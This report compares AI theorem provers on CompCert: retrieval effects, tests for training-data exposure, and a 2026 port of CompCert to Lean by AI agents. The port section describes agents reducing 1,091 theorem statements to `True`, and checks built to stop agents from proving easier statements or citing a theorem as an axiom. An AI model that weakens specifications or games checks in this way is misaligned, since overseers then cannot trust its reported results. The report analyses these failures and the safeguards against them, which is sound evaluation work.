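These counts cover all the projects together, with no separate results for CompCert. In them, retrieved proofs help far more than retrieved lemma statements, probably in part because a similar proof often names the lemmas it uses, so a separate list adds little.

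In the second experiment, the model proved 89 theorems without retrieval. Training it on files from the same projects added 38, while giving it retrieval instead added 71. So having relevant proofs in the prompt helped this model more than training on the project did.

Rango did nearly as well when Thompson and colleagues replaced both of its searches with the lines directly before the theorem. It proved 3,259 of the 10,396 benchmark theorems this way, compared with 3,325 normally. Alternating between the two methods raised the total to 3,478. Much of the useful context evidently comes from proofs just above the theorem in the same file, although some theorems need material from further away.

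### Access to neighbouring proofs

In the 2020 test, Proverbot9001 had trained on other CompCert files but had no access to the proofs in the test files. Rango hasn't trained on CompCert's proofs (apart from any in DeepSeek-Coder's original training data), but it can retrieve the human proofs of earlier theorems in the same file.

The proofs of the lemmas `eval_mulhs` and `eval_mulhu` differ in only one name. Under the 2020 rules, a tool has to find each proof separately, but with Rango's access, it can prove the second lemma almost by copying the proof of the first.

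For every theorem, Rango has the human proofs of the earlier ones, including those it failed to prove itself. This is realistic for someone who is halfway through a project and wants help with the next lemma, but it means the 32.5% is not the share of CompCert that Rango could prove if it started with no proofs.

Tools tested on the 2020 split, including ProofWala, have stayed near 20%. *QEDCartographer*, by Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, describes a tool that learns to estimate how many steps remain in a proof and searches the most promising states first. The tool proved 103 theorems (20.3%) from the same 13 files, which they count as containing 507 theorems rather than 501.

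Tactician proved 23.4% of CompCert theorems without a language model, by reusing tactics from similar proof states. This is further evidence that access to neighbouring proofs helps, but the theorems and search limits differ too much between evaluations to measure by how much.

Similar goals don't always have similar proofs. In *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses a language model to write a proof plan in English, then retrieves lemmas and proofs whose descriptions match the plan.

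Their worked example is a CompCert lemma, `dl_align_app`, about data items laid out one after another in memory. It states that the list joining `l1` and `l2` is correctly aligned from position `pos` exactly when `l1` is aligned from `pos` and `l2` is aligned from the position where `l1` ends. The model first fixed `pos` and then used induction on `l1`. Coq accepted both commands, but the induction hypothesis was useless because it covered only lists that start at `pos`, and the rest of `l1` starts one item later.

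To catch such mistakes, the agent has the model review its own use of risky tactics such as `induction`. The review identified the problem, and the agent proved the lemma on its next attempt. With the same number of model calls, the agent proved 22.58% more CoqStoq theorems than the best previous agent. That figure covers the whole benchmark, so the gain on CompCert could be larger or smaller.

### Prior exposure

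CompCert's proofs have been public for years, and companies train language models on huge amounts of public code. A model's training data may therefore include the human proof of a theorem it is later tested on. Coq can't detect this, because it only checks whether a proof is valid. Even a model that can't reproduce any complete proof has an advantage if it has learned from the training data that `TrivialExists` finishes many proofs in one CompCert file.

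Tools trained from scratch on known data don't have this problem, so it doesn't affect Proverbot9001's 2020 result on CompCert. Kaufman and colleagues cite this advantage as a reason for using variants of Proverbot9001, rather than language models, in ProofCoop, which combines several models in one search. They tested ProofCoop on CoqGym.

Thompson and colleagues could control only the second of Rango's two training stages. They removed any training file containing a theorem statement identical to one in the benchmark. This matters because other compilers build on CompCert, including CompCertTSO, Compositional CompCert and CompCertM, all cited by Wang and colleagues. A file copied from CompCert would remain only if every theorem statement in it had changed at least slightly. Many of the older copies probably don't compile in Coq 8.18 anyway.

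The first stage is the original training of DeepSeek-Coder, whose exact contents aren't public. To check its effect, Thompson and colleagues tested the tools on BB5, a project about the busy beaver problem, and PnV, a library of logic and other mathematics. Both first appeared on GitHub after the training data's cutoff date.

| Tool | BB5 (483 theorems) | PnV (688 theorems) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
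| Rango | 186 | 166 | 30.1% |
| Tactician | 163 | 168 | 28.3% |
| Proverbot9001 | 104 | 113 | 18.5% |

Rango's success rate is slightly below its 32.0% on the main benchmark, which is reassuring. But its lead over Tactician, which can't have been exposed in this way, fell from 29% to 6%. If prior exposure caused that entire fall and Rango's true lead on CompCert were also 6%, Rango would have proved about 25% of CompCert rather than 32.5%.

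The same calculation with Proverbot9001 gives a different answer. Rango's lead over Proverbot9001 was 62% on the new projects, and the same lead on CompCert would mean a success rate of about 35%, which is higher than Rango's actual rate. Rango's lead over Tactician also varies a lot among the 12 older projects. It was no more than 11% in five of them, and Tactician was ahead in one of those five. So the smaller lead on the new projects may only reflect what kind of projects they are.

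Rango's other results suggest that it relies little on memorised proofs. A model that had memorised the proofs wouldn't need to retrieve similar ones, but Rango's success rate fell from 30.0% to 18.6% without retrieval. Training on other files from the same projects then helped it considerably, which would be surprising if it had already memorised much of those projects. On the theorems that all three tools proved, the median Rango proof was 23 character edits away from the human one, although most of these proofs were short. None of this evidence is specific to CompCert, and it doesn't rule out that the model memorised some proofs.

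### Controls for larger models

Larger models can generally memorise more, so memorisation is a greater concern for GPT-4 than for Rango's small model. Thakur and colleagues checked COPRA for memorisation only on miniF2F, the set of competition problems, and not on the 57 CompCert lemmas it proved.

Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Cobblestone*, used newer projects to control for exposure in GPT-4. Their tool has GPT-4 write a whole proof, keeps the parts that Coq accepts, and works on the broken parts separately with CoqHammer and further calls to GPT-4. They didn't run COPRA because of the cost. (They describe its CompCert sample as theorems that Proverbot9001 couldn't prove, but Proverbot9001 had proved 98 of the 118.)

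The Cobblestone paper reports no results for CompCert. Its test set has 100 theorems from CoqGym, which was public before GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and 100 from each of three projects begun later: BB5, PnV and Wigderson (a verified graph-colouring algorithm). The paper also reports results for PALM, another tool based on GPT-4, which was run 15 times per theorem to match Cobblestone's token use.

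| Tool | CoqGym | Wigderson | PnV | BB5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| PALM | 52% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| Proverbot9001 | 17% | 10% | 12% | 23% |

Cobblestone's success rate falls from 48% on CoqGym to an average of 42% on the newer projects. This may be because the newer theorems are harder, rather than because its language model had already seen the older ones. CoqHammer, which has no language model, also falls, from 30% to 26%, and Cobblestone proves about 1.6 times as many theorems as CoqHammer in both cases. The comparison isn't perfect, because Cobblestone uses CoqHammer and the two scores will tend to move together.

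PALM falls further, from 52% to 35%. Harder theorems would explain nearly half of that drop if they reduced PALM's success rate by the same proportion as CoqHammer's. The rest could be due to exposure or, with samples of 100, to chance. These controls would reveal a tool that depended mostly on memory, but they could easily miss an advantage of five or ten points.

Another approach is to test tools on theorems that have no public proofs. In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on lemmas generated from C programs and on lemmas about Linux kernel code. They report no CompCert results, but they list earlier results for other tools on 200 of the generated lemmas. Proverbot9001 proved 28% of these and Rango proved 20%, whereas Rango was well ahead on CompCert.

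The reversal may have occurred because Rango had remembered CompCert's proofs. It could also have occurred because lemmas with no human proofs leave Rango with few similar proofs to retrieve, and those are its main source of help. A test of this kind can separate these explanations only if the tool still has related proofs to work from.

The 2026 study of models with downloadable weights, *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, reports CompCert results for only ten theorems. With one attempt at each theorem, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4 each proved two. The other four models and the baseline of automatic tactics proved none. The 95% interval for a model that proves two out of ten is about 6% to 51%.

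The ten theorems also aren't a random sample of CompCert. Each prompt included everything in the file before the theorem, and the study excluded any theorem whose prompt exceeded 24,000 tokens, which rules out theorems late in long files. The researchers checked that no prompt contained the human proof of any test theorem, so a model couldn't copy a proof from its prompt, though it could still remember one it saw in training.

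## AI agents re-proving the whole compiler core in Lean

Between 11 August and 24 September 2026, one person directing many AI agents in parallel moved the core of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq (Coq's current name) to Lean. The agents closed all 4,908 obligations that Wang and colleagues list. An automatic stage completed 4,267 of the 4,738 obligations that were open when it began, or 90.1%.

Each obligation on this list is a whole theorem or another item that needs a proof, not a single goal inside a proof. The list leaves out many of the supporting lemmas the agents wrote.

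The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, using GPT-5.6 Sol at first and GPT-6 Astra from 17 September. The expert, one of the paper's four authors, sent them 1,071 substantive messages. Nearly nine in ten were about workflow, such as assigning proofs or scheduling reviews, and only three proposed a technical solution. The agents evidently worked out the proofs themselves, though these counts don't measure how many hours the expert spent or how much any one message mattered.

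### Statements before proofs

Agents first translated CompCert's definitions and theorem statements into Lean and left most of the proofs blank. In eleven broad rounds of review, other agents compared the translation with the Rocq source and repaired the errors they found. The expert then accepted the result and froze the statements. By that point, 170 of the 4,908 obligations had proofs.

The order matters because CompCert's modules depend heavily on one another. If agents start proving too early, an error in a shared definition can invalidate finished work in many other modules.

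Review and repair used 49.0 billion of the project's 83.5 billion recorded tokens, more than twice as many as the main proof stage. Wang and colleagues think fewer rounds might have been enough, since the last problem with broad consequences turned up in the third.

### The automatic stage

A scheduling program picked obligations whose dependencies were ready and gave each agent up to four from the same file. Related obligations often need the same definitions and lemmas, so an agent can reuse what it has read. A larger batch risks filling the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before the agent finishes. The developers chose four for practical reasons and didn't compare it with other batch sizes.

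Each agent worked in its own copy of the project and could write only to files that no other agent was editing. It adapted the Rocq proofs to Lean's libraries and tactics. Every attempt had a limit, so a difficult obligation couldn't hold up the rest. If an agent left some of its batch unfinished, the scheduler reassigned those obligations one at a time. An agent that suspected a translation error could report it for review but couldn't change the statement.

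Before adding a proof to the project, the program checked that:

- the theorem had exactly the frozen statement
- all earlier definitions and proofs were intact
- the project still built
- the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones

The first check stopped agents from proving an easier statement, and the last stopped them from declaring the theorem as an axiom and then citing it. The program also kept partial results, such as two proved obligations out of four, along with any helper lemmas they needed.

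### The 471 obligations left over

The expert stopped the automatic stage with work still in the queue. Wang and colleagues give these milestones:

| Milestone | Completed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Statements accepted | 170 | 4,738 |
| Automatic stage stopped | 4,437 | 471 |
| Switch to a simpler task list | 4,732 | 176 |
| End of the port | 4,908 | 0 |

Automatic and guided work overlapped, so a few proofs in the second row may have come from guided sessions. The stage also ran on two models, so 90.1% isn't the score of either one.

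Of the 471 unfinished obligations, 161 concerned the theory of machine integers, 36 concerned values and 23 concerned memory. Nearly half came from these three basic areas rather than from the big simulation theorems. The other 251 included proofs about compiler passes.

Some of the 471 unfinished obligations were surely hard. Others were unfinished because the scheduler hadn't yet retried everything in its queue, or because it couldn't start them until the results they depended on were available. One hard lemma about integers could therefore delay several easy ones. "Unfinished" here can mean that no agent had made a serious attempt, whereas a prover that fails on a theorem in the 2020 test has at least tried it.

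The recorded token use also suggests that the leftover obligations weren't exceptionally hard. The main proof stage used about 5.2 million tokens per completed obligation, including failed attempts. The final phase of guided work used fewer per obligation. Its 745 million tokens average 1.6 million if the phase covered all 471 obligations, or 4.2 million if it covered only the last 176. But by then the agents had a stronger model and thousands of finished lemmas to build on.

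In the guided sessions, each agent focused on one file. The expert told agents which files to finish, allowed longer timeouts, and started fresh sessions when the old ones had accumulated too much text. The agents devised the proof strategies and the supporting lemmas. In the two-day final phase, the expert's prompts totaled 1,279 tokens, or roughly a thousand words.

### False statements and empty ones

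A few obligations could not be proved because translation errors had made them false. One was a theorem about floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a whole number (the mantissa) times a power of two. For a format with `prec` bits of precision and a maximum exponent `emax`, the theorem states roughly that any properly represented value below 2^emax passes the format's test for being in range.

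The Rocq version of the theorem assumes that `prec` is positive and smaller than `emax`. The Lean translation lost both assumptions because Lean drops local assumptions that a declaration doesn't explicitly mention. An agent found a counterexample with `prec` = 2 and `emax` = 1. The number 1, with mantissa 1 and exponent 0, is below 2^1, but it fails the range test, which requires the exponent to be at most `emax` − `prec`, or −1. Lean's kernel checked the counterexample, and the agents restored the missing assumptions before proving the theorem.

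In the other case, an error in the code for converting between number formats made four obligations false. Widening the single-precision number 1.0 to double precision and then converting it to an integer gave 0. The agents proved in Lean that the four obligations were false, which showed that the definition needed repair and that searching longer for proofs would be useless.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simpler example of the same problem. Its two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but allows all the numbers to be zero. Lean accepts this as a statement, but nobody can prove it because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

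Errors that weaken a statement are more dangerous for a success count than errors that make it false, because they make the proof easier. Proof work exposes a false statement, since its proof never succeeds. The worst case in the port was the 1,091 statements that the translating agents had reduced to `True`. The project's apparently correct build had compiled only the root file, which imported none of the translated modules. Even a working build would have accepted `True` as a valid statement.

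If all 1,091 had remained on the list of obligations, they would have made up about 22% of it, and a program that could prove only `True` would have scored higher than Proverbot9001's 19.36%.

In one of the three technical proposals, the expert tentatively suggested repairing the empty statements by replacing them with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts for missing material. An agent objected that this would leave the statements undefined. It proposed restoring each exact statement and leaving only the proof blank, and the expert agreed.

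Weakened statements are common in machine translation between proof assistants. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) examined 322 translations of competition problems that Lean had accepted as valid statements. An automatic check showed that 174 of them (54%) were equivalent to the reference version. The check is incomplete, so some of the other 148 may also be equivalent. In 16 cases it derived the translation from the reference but not the reverse, as one would expect if the translation had lost part of the claim.

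The audits in the Lean port were much more thorough than this, but not all of them ended with a clean result. In the last review of the obligation list, 25 of the project's 166 units had no accepted result. The expert waived two planned final checks after a limited repair and recheck.

Wang and colleagues also compared the Lean compiler with the original. For 18,807 programs compiled with optimisation, the two produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. This is strong evidence that the agents translated those compiler passes faithfully, but the comparison doesn't test the theorem statements or the Lean definition of C. If that definition wrongly classed some programs as having undefined behaviour, the correctness theorem would give no useful guarantee about them, and the test results would stay the same.

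The compiler's overall guarantee holds even if some helper lemmas are weaker than the originals, as long as the final theorem and the definitions of C and assembly match the original, because Lean has checked that the final proof works with the lemmas as they stand. But the count of 4,908 equals the number of CompCert results re-proved only if every statement on the list is faithful.

A stricter method is to prove that each translation is equivalent to its source. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* did this for all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook. AI agents wrote the translations, and Rocq checked a proof of equivalence for each. Mutual implication is too weak a test of equivalence, because any two true statements imply each other, so `True` would be an acceptable translation of "this compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore also required the parts of the two statements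 to correspond.

The equivalence proofs came to about 215,000 lines, for 6,000 lines of Rocq statements. Nobody has written such proofs for the CompCert port, where the evidence that the two versions agree comes from audits and tests.

### Why 90% and 19% are not scores on one test

The biggest difference between the port and the 2020 test is that the port's agents could read the human proof of the theorem they were proving, which Sanchez-Stern and colleagues withheld in 2020. A human proof shows which variable to use for induction, how to split the cases and which earlier lemmas matter. Sun and colleagues' agent could have avoided its first mistake on `dl_align_app` if it had been able to read the human proof.

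Prior exposure also matters much less for the port, because the model is allowed to look up the proofs it might remember.

Having the original proof doesn't make translating it trivial. Wu and colleagues gave five models complete proof files from real libraries, and each model had one attempt, without feedback, to translate each file into another proof assistant. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 36 of 696 translations (5.2%). A translation counted only if the whole file compiled, and the files contained 21 lemmas on average, so the success rate per lemma would have been higher.

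Part of the difficulty is that a Rocq proof relies on Rocq's libraries. CompCert's lemma `mul2_add` states that adding a floating-point number to itself gives the same result as multiplying it by two. The human proof gets this from Flocq, a Rocq library about floating-point arithmetic. In an early trial with Lean's own floating-point model, the agents found that the rounding lemmas they needed didn't exist. They had to prove, among other things, that

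round(2m, e) = round(m, e + 1)

where round(m, e) is the result of rounding m·2^e. Both sides round the same number, but Lean needed a proof that its rounding procedure treats the two representations alike.

Proverbot9001 couldn't have added such a lemma, whereas the agents could write new lemmas, read Lean's error messages and start again. Their 90.1% was also an interim result that rose to 100% a few days later, while Proverbot9001's 19.36% was its final result at those settings.

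The theorems also differ. The port covered the whole core, including 554 obligations from Flocq, rather than 13 files. The agents had to deal with every long proof, the kind on which Proverbot9001 rarely succeeded. Wang and colleagues don't break down the automatic stage's results by the length of the human proof, so it isn't known whether the agents also succeeded less often on theorems with longer proofs.

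The main proof stage used 22.1 billion recorded tokens, 92% of them cached input, meaning text the model had already processed in an earlier request. The port averaged 5.2 million tokens per completed obligation, about 27 times the maximum of roughly 190,000 that COPRA, the GPT-4 agent from 2023, could send per theorem on CompCert.

Cached text is cheap, so the cost was lower than one would expect from the token count. The recorded tokens of the main proof stage would cost about $16,000, or $4 per completed obligation, at the rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* documentation, and about $41,000 at those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. The true cost for that mix of models should lie between these figures, plus an unknown amount for surcharges and for sessions that recorded no usage (about 3,000 across the whole project). On the same basis, the entire port would cost between $58,000 and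 $144,000.

Wang and colleagues didn't run the agents with the Rocq proofs hidden, which would have shown how much the human proofs helped. A later experiment gives partial evidence. They gave GPT-6 Astra the finished Lean port for 24 active hours and asked it to make the compiled programs run faster. Without further human input, it added path splitting, loop unrolling and instruction scheduling, and proved all three correct. These passes and their proofs were new, not ported from CompCert 3.17, though the agent may have seen similar work in training.

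The scheduling pass swaps neighbouring instructions that don't affect each other. After one instruction of a swapped pair has run, the original program and the translated one have executed different instructions, so their states don't match. The agent's proof tracks this partial progress until both instructions have run, then shows that the states agree again. It also covers programs that jump directly to the second instruction of a pair, in which case the first must not run.

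At least one current model can prove substantial new theorems about CompCert without a human-written version to adapt. But the agent chose which optimisations to attempt and could drop any whose proofs failed, so the experiment gives no success rate. In a separate run on the original Rocq compiler with the same time budget, GPT-6 Astra added no verified passes. Two other models, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1, added none in either language.
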